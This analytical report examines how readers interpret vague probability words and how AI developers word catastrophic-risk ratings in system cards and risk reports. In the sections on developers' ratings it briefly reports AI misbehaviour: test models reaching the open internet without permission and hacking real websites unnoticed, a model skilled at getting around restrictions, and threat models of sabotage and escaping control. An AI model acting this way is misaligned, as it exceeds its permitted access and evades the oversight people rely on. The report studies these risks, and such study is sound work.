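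For example, suppose "unlikely" could mean anything from 0 to 33%, and the reader gives every value equal weight. If guessing too low and guessing too high are equally bad, the best estimate is the middle of the range, 16.5%. If guessing too low is nine times as bad as guessing too high, the best estimate is nine-tenths of the way up the range, 29.7%. The reader's estimate nearly doubles even though the word and the evidence are the same.

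The size of the shift depends on how vague the phrase is. If the reader is sure that "unlikely" means 15–18%, weighting underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates raises the estimate only from 16.5% to 17.7%. However lopsided the weighting becomes, the estimate stays within the range. At 99 to one, the reader with the wide range gets 32.7%, only about three points more than at nine to one. So on this explanation, the effect should level off as harms become extreme, unless the reader also doubts the range itself.

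Phrases for very small probabilities are different because their ranges can cover several orders of magnitude. A reader might think that "very low" could mean anything from one in a million to one in a hundred, and give equal weight to each factor of ten. If overestimating and underestimating the risk are equally bad, this reader's best estimate is one in ten thousand. If underestimating is nine times as bad, the best estimate is about one in 250. That is forty times as high, but the increase is only 0.4 of a percentage point, so an experiment that measures percentage points would barely detect it.

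The derivation assumes that the harm from an error grows steadily with the size of the error. Real harm may jump at some point, as when a flood tops a wall. Nobody thinks readers do this calculation in their heads. Weber suggests that people start from the ordinary meaning of the phrase and then consider other probabilities, spending more time on the high ones when they fear the outcome.

Similar shifts occur when people judge prices. Weber describes an experiment by Birnbaum and Stegner in which participants judged the "true" value of a used car from several other people's estimates. Participants advising the buyer, who loses money if the figure is too high, gave more weight to the low estimates, and those advising the seller gave more weight to the high ones. Weber illustrates this with a mechanic who values an old Volvo at $2,300 and an uncle who values it at $1,800. Someone who trusts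 the mechanic more might value the car at $2,025 as a buyer but $2,275 as a seller.

### The importance of being able to act

An error can do harm only if somebody will act on the estimate. The theory therefore predicts that the severity effect should disappear when nobody can control the outcome. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, tested this without using any probability words. They began with the sour and poisonous apples in the farmer's orchard, and severity raised the estimates in each of three experiments. The effect was small, and smallest in the largest experiment, where severity accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers.

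Two other experiments in Harris's thesis found no effect of severity. In both, a bomber was running out of fuel and had to drop its bomb on the area below. Participants used a map to estimate the chance that the bomb would miss a river and explode on land, which was either a crowded city or empty fields. They gave about the same probability for both. One difference from the orchard scenario is that the farmer could still keep his daughter away from the danger, while nobody could do anything about the bomb.

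The researchers then directly varied the farmer's control over the outcome. In one version of the story with the deadly apples, he was considering an electric fence and wanted an estimate to help him decide. In the other, he had already done everything he could. Estimates were higher when he still had a decision to make. When he didn't, they were about the same as other participants had given for sour apples, so the lack of control seems to have removed the whole effect of severity.

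The final experiment varied both severity and control. Debris from military training flights could fall on either a town or wasteland, and the air force was either still choosing a site or already committed to one. Severity raised the estimates only when the air force still had a choice, as the theory predicts. But the formal test of whether control changed the effect of severity was not statistically significant, even with 205 participants, so the evidence that control matters is only suggestive.

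Harris uses control to explain the mixed results in Weber and Hilton's medical research. Severity reliably raised readings only in one set of four scenarios, and the most severe of these involved deciding whether to have a flu shot that carried "a chance" of life-threatening side effects. In the other scenarios, a doctor predicted an illness at a check-up. This explanation is plausible, but it relies heavily on the flu shot scenario, which differed from the others in more ways than control. It also fits badly with the French experiment, where a doctor only predicted deafness and severity still had an effect. Asymmetric loss may not be needed to explain the French result, since tact accounts for most of the gap.

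*Interdependence of utility and probability estimates* (De Moliere, 2015), a thesis on social power, offers further support. In four experiments, only people who felt powerful gave higher probabilities to bad events. De Moliere attributes this to their greater sense of control, and supports that explanation by varying whether anyone could control the event. If the finding carries over to written hedges, a minister reading about a danger might attach a higher probability to "unlikely" than a member of the public who can do nothing about it.

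### Precaution or belief?

Weber sees these shifts as responses to the consequences people face, not as errors in thinking, and Harris similarly calls them rational. This view has some merit, because a patient who takes a vague "slight chance" of cancer to mean the high end of what the doctor might have meant will probably book the check-up.

But the patient is taking a precaution, while the participants in many of these experiments were asked what they believed. What a doctor meant by "slight chance" doesn't depend on how much a mistake would harm the patient. If the middle of a reader's range is 16.5%, an answer of 29.7% is reasonable as a precaution but is a poor estimate of what the writer meant.

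Mixing probability and severity can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a flood would do $100 million of damage, and a barrier that prevents it costs $20 million. A report calls the flood "unlikely", and the mayor takes this to mean anything from 0 to 33%. The midpoint is 16.5%, so the expected damage is $16.5 million and the barrier isn't worth its price. If the mayor raises the probability to 29.7% because the flood would be so harmful, the expected damage becomes $29.7 million and the town builds the barrier. The mayor has counted the harm twice, once in choosing the probability and again in multiplying that probability by the damage.

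A reader who uses the cautious number only as a rough signal of how worried to be does less harm than one who passes it on, because the next person will take it as an estimate and may add another margin.

For very small probabilities, though, some upward shift is correct even without extra caution. A reader who thinks "very low" could mean anything from one in a million to one in a hundred has a middle guess of one in ten thousand. Expected harm depends on the average of the possible values, and the few high ones pull the average up to about one in 900. Using the middle guess would therefore underestimate the expected harm by a factor of about eleven. An experimenter who saw this reader give a high number couldn't assume that fear was the cause.

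It is hard to know whether people who give the higher number believe it. Harris thinks they probably do, partly because of a bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese. Pairs of participants haggled over a used truck, and each privately estimated the other's limit, the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would accept. The estimates were too optimistic, and participants had no tactical reason to misreport them because their opponents never saw them. When the real limits came out, some participants concluded that their opponents were lying. But these people were hoping for a good deal, and someone who fears a disaster may be more aware of erring on the safe side.

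### Vivid images and strong feelings

Weber and Hilton suggested a "worry effect", in which severe events draw attention to higher probabilities. This could happen if people imagine the bad outcome and imagining it makes it seem more likely.

Risen and Gilovich (2007), in *Another look at why people are reluctant to exchange lottery tickets*, found that people judged a lottery ticket more likely to win if they had given it away, and that this effect was stronger the more they would hate to see it win. They concluded that people can't help imagining the painful result, and that imagining it raises their estimate. According to Improbable Research's *Lottery-ticket fate-tempting in Ithaca* (2010), the four studies had 301 participants in total, and the researchers answered "Yes and no" to the question of whether people really believe this about their tickets.

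Attempts to replicate related work by the same pair have had mixed results. In 2008 they reported that people expect bad luck to follow when someone "tempts fate", and again explained this by how readily the bad outcome comes to mind. FORRT's *Why people are reluctant to tempt fate*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists four attempts to repeat that research. Three failed, and the fourth, a large project called Many Labs 2, had mixed results, with an effect less than half the original size. One of the failures came from a second multi-laboratory project, *Many Labs 5* (2020), which aimed to repeat the research under better conditions than an earlier online attempt. *Magical thinking in predictions of negative events*, by van Wolferen, Inbar and Zeelenberg, reports the effect in both of its replications. There is probably a small real effect, but it concerns superstition about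 provoking fate, and none of these experiments tested how people read a hedge.

The orchard experiments are more directly relevant. Readers should find it equally easy to imagine the farmer's daughter eating a poisonous apple whether or not her father can put up a fence. If imagining it were enough to raise the estimate, his ability to put up a fence shouldn't matter.

The fourth explanation is bodily arousal, such as a racing heart. In *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, Vosgerau (2010) argued that having a stake in an event makes people tense or excited, and that they mistake this feeling for a sense that the event is likely. If so, hopes should have this effect as well as fears. Vosgerau reported four studies in support, including one with football fans.

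The finding hasn't held up well. De Molière failed to reproduce Vosgerau's results in four experiments, and measurements of participants' skin responses, which rise with arousal, did not support the theory either. FORRT's *How prevalent is wishful thinking?* lists one published replication, by de Molière and Harris, in which the combined data favoured no effect. Harris also developed the rival theory of asymmetric loss, so a replication by someone without a stake in the dispute would be welcome. Still, the orchard results are a problem for the arousal explanation too. Fear usually goes with a lack of control, as Harris notes, so a theory based on fear should predict the highest estimates when the farmer is helpless, but estimates were lower in that case.

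### When the speaker is describing its own product

When a company publishes a risk assessment of its own product, readers may well think that it wrote "unlikely" to protect itself. Few will think it chose the word to spare their feelings, as a family doctor might.

Sirota and Juanchich report that in earlier research, listeners thought experts announcing bad news were mainly protecting themselves. The speakers in their own study more often said they wanted to inform. Those speakers were amateurs advising a friend, and people may not admit to selfish motives, so the gap between what listeners suspect and what speakers intend could be smaller than it looks. But listeners seem ready to suspect self-protection even in an expert with nothing to sell. Weber makes the related point that a used-car buyer will probably discount the salesman's estimate because the salesman has an interest in the price.

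Speakers who want to protect themselves can understate a risk to avoid ridicule for a false alarm, or overstate it to avoid blame for a disaster. In the story about the used car, 10 of the 24 self-protective speakers chose a phrase that was too weak and another 10 chose one that was too strong. A company could likewise play down a danger to keep its customers, or mention a remote one to avoid being accused later of keeping quiet. Readers will infer a higher probability than the phrase suggests if they suspect the first motive, and a lower one if they suspect the second.

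Distrust of a company produces a severity effect only if it grows with the harm, because a reader who distrusts the company equally in every case will adjust everything it publishes. Suppose that readers who take "unlikely" at face value put it at 15%, and readers who think the company is understating the danger put it at 30%. If 20% of readers are suspicious about a minor fault, the average reading is 18%. If 60% are suspicious about a catastrophe, because the company has more to lose by admitting to it, the average is 24%. Bonnefon and Villejoubert found the same mechanism for tact, with readers inferring kindness rather than self-interest. Their work concerned doctors and friends, so applying it to companies is an extrapolation. An experiment could test it by giving readers the same sentence attributed to a manufacturer and to an independent inspector.

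Asymmetric loss depends on what the reader can do, not on who wrote the sentence, so it could apply to a company's statement as readily as to a doctor's. For a regulator who can delay a product, missing a real danger would usually be the worse mistake. An investor who loses money by selling too early may have more to lose from overestimating the danger, and so guess low. Most members of the public can do very little about a company's product, so on Harris's account the severity of the harm should hardly change how they read the word.

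## Which words do AI developers use for catastrophic risks?

Developers make three kinds of statement about catastrophic risk, and only one is about how likely a catastrophe is. All three appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards.

| Subject | Anthropic's words | What the words describe |
|---|---|---|
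| Outcome | "low, but still not negligible" | The risk of catastrophe from known types of chemical and biological weapon, with safeguards in place |
| Capability | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | Whether the model can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons |
| Evidence | "difficult to say with full confidence" | Whether the model can significantly help people with basic training to make known weapons |

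A capability statement covers only what the model can do, while an outcome statement covers the whole chain of events, including who might misuse the model and whether the safeguards would stop them. The two can easily suggest different levels of risk. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was "not yet at the level of capability" to help well-resourced groups produce novel weapons, yet it gave novel weapons the highest of its four risk ratings. This was probably because it was thinking of weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 and considered the whole scenario "inherently uncertain". A reader who took the capability statement as a forecast would have ranked the four risks wrongly.

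### Above or below a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance and that triggers stronger safeguards. Saying that a model "does not cross" a threshold is only as informative as the threshold's definition, which can change. In February the test for novel weapons was whether the model could give "uplift", meaning useful help, to people who already had good resources. By September it was whether the model could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The second test is harder to meet, because a model can help a chemist long before it can replace one. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August assessment, accepts the new definition as a reasonable main scenario but worries that it ignores other routes to such a weapon. Two reports in a row can therefore place a model below the threshold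 without showing that the danger has stayed the same.

Anthropic uses numbers much more freely when it writes about capabilities than when it writes about catastrophes. In the September card, part of its threshold for automated AI research is that models would have to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a price within a factor of five of competitive. It also looks for a doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI, and it expects that a model able to replace its staff would score at least 85% on an internal test. A company can measure these things, but Anthropic has no record of catastrophes to count, and it describes their likelihood in words.

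Probability words can also apply to capabilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 before release and concluded that it was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model either can or can't do this, so "likely" expresses uncertainty about an existing fact. To estimate the chance of a disaster, a reader still has to judge what would follow if the model has this ability.

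Developers sometimes word the same judgment in several ways. In the summary of the September card, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", the ability to help people with basic training make known weapons. In the main text, it finds the question hard to answer with full confidence and explains that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having them. After the test results, it concludes that the model "may cross" the threshold. All three wordings lead to the same safeguards, so the difference matters little in practice inside the company. But someone who reads only the summary will think Anthropic
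 found that the model has these capabilities, when it was treating the model that way as a precaution.

### What "cannot rule out" leaves open

Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its upcoming model Astra because, in Axios's paraphrase, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. "Critical" is the higher of the two capability thresholds in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, so the statement concerns a very dangerous level of ability. Readers cannot tell from it how likely Astra was to have reached that level.

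To rule something out, a developer needs enough evidence to put its probability below some standard. If the standard is 1%, a developer that has barely tested its model and thinks the chance of a critical capability is 50% can't rule it out. Neither can a developer that has tested for months and lowered its estimate to 2%. Both can publish the same sentence saying so, although one probability is 25 times the other. Readers who don't know the standard can't even tell that the probability is above 1%.

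The capability is also only the first step towards a catastrophe. Suppose that, if the model has the capability, there is a 10% chance that somebody attempts a catastrophic attack with it and a 10% chance that the safeguards then fail. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 200, for the developer that puts the chance of the capability at 50%, and one in 5,000 for the developer that puts it at 2%.

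Anthropic has used the phrase with an even stricter standard. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April assessment of a model called Claude Mythos Preview, covers the possibility that somebody deliberately corrupts a model's training data. The company has measures against most such attacks but "cannot rule them out definitively", which is true of almost any attack in computer security.

How hard a danger is to rule out is also a poor guide to how severe it is. In a pilot risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) was least able to rule out the model sabotaging the company by leaking proprietary information. Of all the dangers in that report, this was also the furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm.

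A developer may become less able to rule out a risk because its tests are too easy for newer models. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident than before in its assessment of an internal model, "Model 2", because its most concrete tests no longer detect increases in capability. A test that every recent model passes can't show that the next one lacks a dangerous ability. "Cannot rule out" may therefore become more common as models improve, even where safeguards keep the danger constant.

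### Anthropic's ratings before August 2026

Anthropic has published the longest series of worded ratings for one kind of danger, harm from a model's own misaligned actions. The series begins with the pilot report, finalised in October 2025. In its summary, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". In the introduction, it omitted the word "completely". It also wrote there that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of this kind, and referred to evidence that they "do not pose a catastrophic risk", which, taken literally, would mean no risk at all. The writers presumably meant all four phrases to express the same conclusion.

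Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated four risks in a single table. Sabotage and known chemical and biological weapons were both rated "very low but not negligible". Automated research, where AI speeds up technical progress so much that it upsets the balance of power or escapes control, was rated "very low", and novel weapons were rated "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The plain "very low" is ambiguous. It could mean the same as "very low but not negligible", in which case the extra words add nothing, or it could be a lower grade, which would imply the strong claim that the risk from automated research is negligible.

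Just below the table, Anthropic summed up all four risks as "low", so the word was both a grade in the table and a general description of everything in it. In a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic had again rated the risk "very low but not negligible". Axios made the same simplification in *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), reporting that the company considered the risk "low, but not negligible". Dropping "very" probably seemed harmless at the time, but six months later the difference between "low" and "very low" was newsworthy.

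In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Unlike the February wording, this comparison gives the direction of the change, but it doesn't give the size. A rise from one in 100,000 to one in 50,000 would fit the description, and so would a rise to one in 1,000 if Anthropic still counts that as "very low".

The April rating also covered a slightly different event. In February the threat included innocent mistakes by a model in high-stakes situations, but in April Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes". It also replaced "catastrophic outcomes" with "significantly harmful outcomes", though this may not have changed the meaning, since both documents gave the same example, an increase of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. Excluding mistakes narrowed the threat, which if anything should have lowered the rating, so the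 true increase between the two models may have been larger than it appears.

Anthropic did make its method clearer in April. For a model to cause harm, it has to attempt something harmful and the attempt has to succeed, so the company assessed the two separately:

probability of harm = probability of an attempt × probability that an attempt succeeds

A model that is better behaved but more capable can lower the first factor and raise the second. This fits what Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview, which it considered its best-aligned model so far but also much better at getting around restrictions. "Very low, but higher" describes the net result, so a reader can't work out either factor from it.

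Three days after publishing the assessment, Anthropic edited two of its sections to clarify that the passages concerned only failures like those it had found in Mythos Preview, "not all future alignment risks". The company evidently does revise sentences when readers might mistake their scope. It has also corrected a rating. In the summary of the first version of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is low". On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) changed this to "very low" to match the main text. The error may have been a simple slip, but "remains" suggests that the writer meant to repeat the existing rating and did not notice that they had raised it by a grade.

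Anthropic continued to use "very low" for another seven weeks. At the end of June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the April wording, describing alignment risk as "very low" but "higher than for previous Sonnet models". On 24 July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described Fable 5's risk as "very low".

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and raised the misalignment rating to "low". In the September system card, Anthropic says it raised the rating to reflect "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, though its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation".

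Mowshowitz writes that in one set of tests, the AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only from a large retrospective review, which it began after trouble at OpenAI. Much of the case for a low rating depends on the company noticing when a model misbehaves, so missing a problem on this scale is a reason to doubt that case.

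Mowshowitz also sets out the core argument of the August report. Anthropic defines risk there as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards don't prevent, which settles, for this rating at least, whether "risk" means probability or expected harm. It divides misalignment into several types and analyses each as a product:

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented

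The report's headings give estimates in words for many of these pieces. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about. If they do, it considers catastrophic harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It calls the expected harm from known misalignment "low".

If these pieces were given as numbers, a reader could multiply and add them to check whether the total is "very low". Because they are given as phrases, the reader has to trust the company's arithmetic, and Mowshowitz found a place where it seems wrong. One of the claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a saboteur's tampering, is "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if that claim belongs in the sum, the overall risk was at least "low" even before adding a margin for uncertainty. Alternatively, Anthropic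 may use "low" more loosely in its headings than in its ratings.

Greater uncertainty can be a perfectly good reason to raise a rating of expected harm. Suppose the arguments, if sound, support a probability of one in 10,000. If there is a 5% chance that they are unsound, and the probability would then be one in 100, the overall probability is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

or about one in 1,700. That is six times as high, although the company still thinks its arguments are very probably right. So Anthropic's explanation is coherent. The trouble is that the new word doesn't contain it. In February the company had kept the level and the uncertainty apart when it rated novel weapons. In August it combined them, and "low" could now mean that the models had become more dangerous or that the company had become less sure about them. The Axios headline, with its "risks rising", suggests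 the first.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for the rating in an outside review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the company's internal version of the report.

Anthropic also dropped "very" from two other ratings between February and September, which drew much less attention. For known chemical and biological weapons, "very low but not negligible" became "low, but still not negligible". For automated research, "very low" became "low". The September card presents only the misalignment rating as a change. In it, Anthropic writes that it will "continue to assess" the risk from automated research as low, and the word "still" in the weapons rating also suggests no change. The weapons rating may have risen because of a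 lapse in safeguards disclosed in the August report. For eleven months, the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. The Next Web considers this the report's most serious disclosure. Readers can find the changes in the ratings by comparing the documents word by word, but can't tell which ones Anthropic intended.

### Other developers, and a warning to investors

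OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI built their 2025 safety policies mainly around capabilities and tests. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that July, it treated the model as "High" for biology as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. This statement, like the later one about Astra, is about evidence. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", and the company reports whether a new model has reached any of them.

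xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 did include numerical limits. For instance, the company wanted its models to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with biological weapons. This is more precise than "low", but it measures how often a safeguard fails in a test. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on how many dangerous people ask, how often they try again and what they can do with an answer. With a failure rate of one in 20, somebody who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success.

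Companies write differently for investors. Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. The headline of The Irish Times article *Anthropic says its AI technology 'could pose catastrophic or existential risk to humanity'* (2026) comes from the warnings in that prospectus. Anthropic also warned that models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, as Associated Press reported in *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

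"Could" means only that an outcome is possible, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million, so it doesn't contradict the "low" that Anthropic had published ten weeks earlier. A company also has good reason to mention remote dangers in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over a risk it left out, while a warning that never comes true does it little harm. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of "Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity" Ahead of IPO* (2026) treats the breadth of the warnings as a sign of how hard it would be for investors to weigh the technology's promise against its dangers. The wording is of little help to them, since it would be equally true of a safe company and a reckless one.

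### Number, period and harm

None of the ratings quoted here has a number beside it, and the pilot report states that the omission was deliberate. The dates in the reports identify the models and evidence behind a rating, not the years in which the harm might occur. The pilot report describes the state of risk in early summer 2025, and the August 2026 report covers models up to 15 July.

Developers define the harm somewhat better, though not in the same way as each other or as the law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, has a definition of its own:

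| Source | Term | Harm it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Catastrophic risk | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |

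An accident that kills 60 people could be a catastrophe under California law but fall far short of one in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. Harms on the scale of the California definition should be much more likely than existential ones, so a risk rated "very low" under Anthropic's definition might not be rated "very low" under California's.

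The February ratings also don't make clear whose risk they describe. Anthropic assessed both the risk its systems add to that from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices, but the summary table has only one rating for each threat. The first risk can be tiny while the second is large. If five companies sell equally dangerous models, removing one company's models may barely reduce the danger, so each company could truthfully report a very low added risk.

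SB 53 does not require developers to express their estimates of catastrophic risk as numbers or in any other particular form. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Its definition of the term begins with a "foreseeable and material risk", a hedged phrase without a number.

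The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, is more specific. Signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. They may use numbers, words or both. One example in the Code pairs the probability "unlikely" with the impact "high". A developer can therefore meet this requirement with the kind of phrase that readers in the experiments interpreted differently as the harm grew. The Code does at least separate likelihood from severity, unlike a single rating such as "low".

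Anthropic said it used words rather than a number in the pilot report because it did not believe it understood the routes to catastrophe well enough "to reach a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". This is a fair argument against publishing a figure like 0.03%, which would suggest knowledge that nobody has. It is a weaker argument against a wide range, because people who disagree about a precise number may still agree that it is below 1%. Agreement on a phrase may also hide disagreement about the odds. Sherman Kent's Board agreed on "serious possibility" while its members had very different odds in mind. The staff who settled on "very low, but not completely negligible" may have disagreed less, but readers can't tell from the phrase.

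## How are these statements likely to be read?

No published experiment appears to have tested how people interpret the probability words in an AI system card or risk report. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from research on weather, medicine and money. Most of that research concerned events that have happened before, and most of it tested "unlikely" or "possible", whereas developers more often write "low risk".

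*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) asked 235 people, including AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public, to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. Some worked from a full impact assessment and others from a short card. Those with the card finished sooner and wrote better emails. The experiment compared formats, not probability words, but it suggests that people can argue about an AI system quite well from a summary alone. If so, many people will read only the summary table of a risk report.

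A public statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) puts the danger from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* notes that people may interpret this comparison in several ways. Someone who rejects the statement might still think AI is a grave danger, but less grave than nuclear war.

Specialists have trouble too. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that qualitative methods leave practitioners "significant room for interpretation".

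### Is "low risk" a probability?

In its September system card, Anthropic assesses "the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low". In ordinary English, "the risk of" an event usually means the chance of it, as in "the risk of rain", so most readers will probably take this as a statement about probability. "Alignment risk is low" sounds more like a judgment of how dangerous the situation is overall, which is closer to Anthropic's definition of risk as expected harm.

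Severity can have opposite effects depending on which of these readings someone uses. Suppose a developer calls a risk "low" whenever it expects fewer than ten deaths a year. For an accident that would kill 1,000 people, "low" then means an annual probability below 1%. For one that would kill 100 million, it means an annual probability below one in ten million. A reader who understands the label this way should infer a lower probability when the outcome is worse. Someone who takes "low" as a plain probability has no reason to do this, and may instead infer a higher one, as readers of "unlikely" did when the island was going to be submerged.

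So the severity experiments don't apply directly to "low risk". The best evidence on such labels comes from the weather forecasters in Southeast Asia. In two of the four countries, they took "very low" and "low" to mean higher likelihoods when the outcome was more severe. But their grid had a separate column for severity, so they knew that the label referred only to likelihood, while readers of a developer's summary table don't know whether it does.

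Readers may also disagree about which event the label covers. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the chance of harm from one interaction with an AI system is usually low, while the chance that some interaction causes harm during a year is much higher. To take a hypothetical case, if each conversation has a one in a billion chance of starting a disaster and people have 100 million independent conversations a year, the chance of at least one disaster is

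1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^100,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot might reasonably call a risk negligible when a government would not. Risk reports describe the total risk, but a member of the public who reads "very low" may well think of the risk in their own conversations.

In some early reactions to the August 2026 risk report, even attentive readers used the labels loosely. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, describes two of the four dangers as having "moved up in severity", although the ratings cover likelihood as well as harm. It also describes automated research as staying at "low", although the February table listed it as "very low". The post treats the higher misalignment rating as a precaution, whereas Axios's headline described AI risks as rising.

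The blogger had read the report closely and called the labels its "least interesting content", preferring the descriptions of what had gone wrong. The severity effect hardly matters for a reader like this, because the label has little influence on their view of the danger. It matters more for someone who reads only the label.

Readers may also find it harder to tell two grades apart when the grades describe a failure. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, describe an earlier experiment in which people distinguished between probability words better when the words described an event's success than its failure. In a forensic case, people likewise distinguished "probable" from "improbable" better when the question was whether a defendant was fit to plead than whether the defendant was unfit. Almost every rating in a risk report is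 about something going wrong. If the finding applies to these ratings, readers will see less difference between "very low" and "low" than the company intended.

### An event with no precedent

The strongest reason to expect readers to infer low probabilities is that no AI system has ever caused a global catastrophe. Readers who interpret "unlikely" using a base rate may therefore start from zero. Others may start from the rate of computer failures, which are common, or of pandemics, which are rare but do happen. The Center for AI Safety's statement compares AI risk to pandemics and nuclear war, which could lead readers to start from one of those.

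A severe outcome can raise a reader's estimate of the probability, and a lack of precedent can lower it, so the net effect depends on how much weight the reader gives to each. Suppose a reader would normally put "unlikely" at 15%, lowers that estimate because they take the base rate to be zero, and adds five percentage points because the outcome is terrible. The final estimate will be above 15% only if the base rate lowered it by less than five points.

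| Weight on the base rate | Reading before severity | Reading after severity |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| One quarter | 11.25% | 16.25% |

The final reading is below the usual 15% with equal weights and above it with the smaller weight. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox found that base rates matter less for low-probability words, which favours the second row, but they didn't test events that have never happened. This evidence is too weak to predict even the direction of the net effect.

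The absence of a precedent is also weaker evidence than it seems. A danger that grows as AI models become more capable may have been impossible five years ago, so a reader can infer little about next year from its absence before then.

### What "unlikely" draws attention to

Two phrases can express the same probability and still lead people to different decisions. Psychologists attribute this partly to directionality, which is whether a phrase draws attention to the event happening, as "a small chance" does, or to it not happening, as "unlikely" does.

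A simple test of directionality is to add a reason and see whether the sentence still sounds natural. It sounds fine to call a landslide "unlikely" because plants are holding the soil in place, but odd to call it "unlikely" because the slope is very steep. The steep slope sounds much better as a reason for saying "there is a small likelihood" of a landslide.

Psychologists applied this test to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's vocabulary, which expresses low probabilities with negative phrases such as "unlikely". They had 100 people rate sentences about passing an exam and another 100 rate sentences about landslides. Both groups rated the negative phrases as fitting better with reasons against the event, and positive phrases of similar strength as fitting better with reasons for it. On a scale from −4 to 4, the gap in the exam sentences was 0.7 to 0.9 points.

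The difference wasn't due to the numbers people had in mind. When 196 Americans and 198 British students estimated the probabilities that the panel meant to convey, they gave much the same answers for negative and positive phrases describing low probabilities.

The researchers then tested decisions with a game. Fifty-five people, mostly students, played landslide experts who had to decide whether to evacuate an area. Each made 48 decisions, half after a negative phrase and half after a positive one. Each phrase described a landslide whose true chance was 1%, 10%, 33% or 66%. Players earned 20 points for a correct evacuation and lost 5 for an unnecessary one. If they chose not to evacuate, they lost 50 points if a landslide happened and none otherwise.

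At every level of probability, people evacuated more often after the positive phrase. The errors changed accordingly:

| Share of decisions | Negative phrases | Positive phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed, and a landslide came | 11% | 6% |
| Evacuated, and none came | 17% | 31% |
| All errors | 28% | 37% |

Players made more mistakes with the positive phrases but earned more points, because the extra mistakes were cheap. The payoffs explain why. If *p* is the chance of a landslide, the expected scores are

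evacuate: 20p − 5(1 − p) = 25p − 5

stay: −50p

Evacuating is better whenever *p* is above 1/15, or about 6.7%. So a player who wanted points should have evacuated at 10%, even though the forecast was "very unlikely". If an unnecessary evacuation had lost the player 50 points instead of 5, the break-even point would have been about 42%, and the people reassured by the negative phrases would often have been right to stay. The game therefore shows that wording can change decisions when the probability it conveys is about the same, but not that positive wording leads to better decisions in general.

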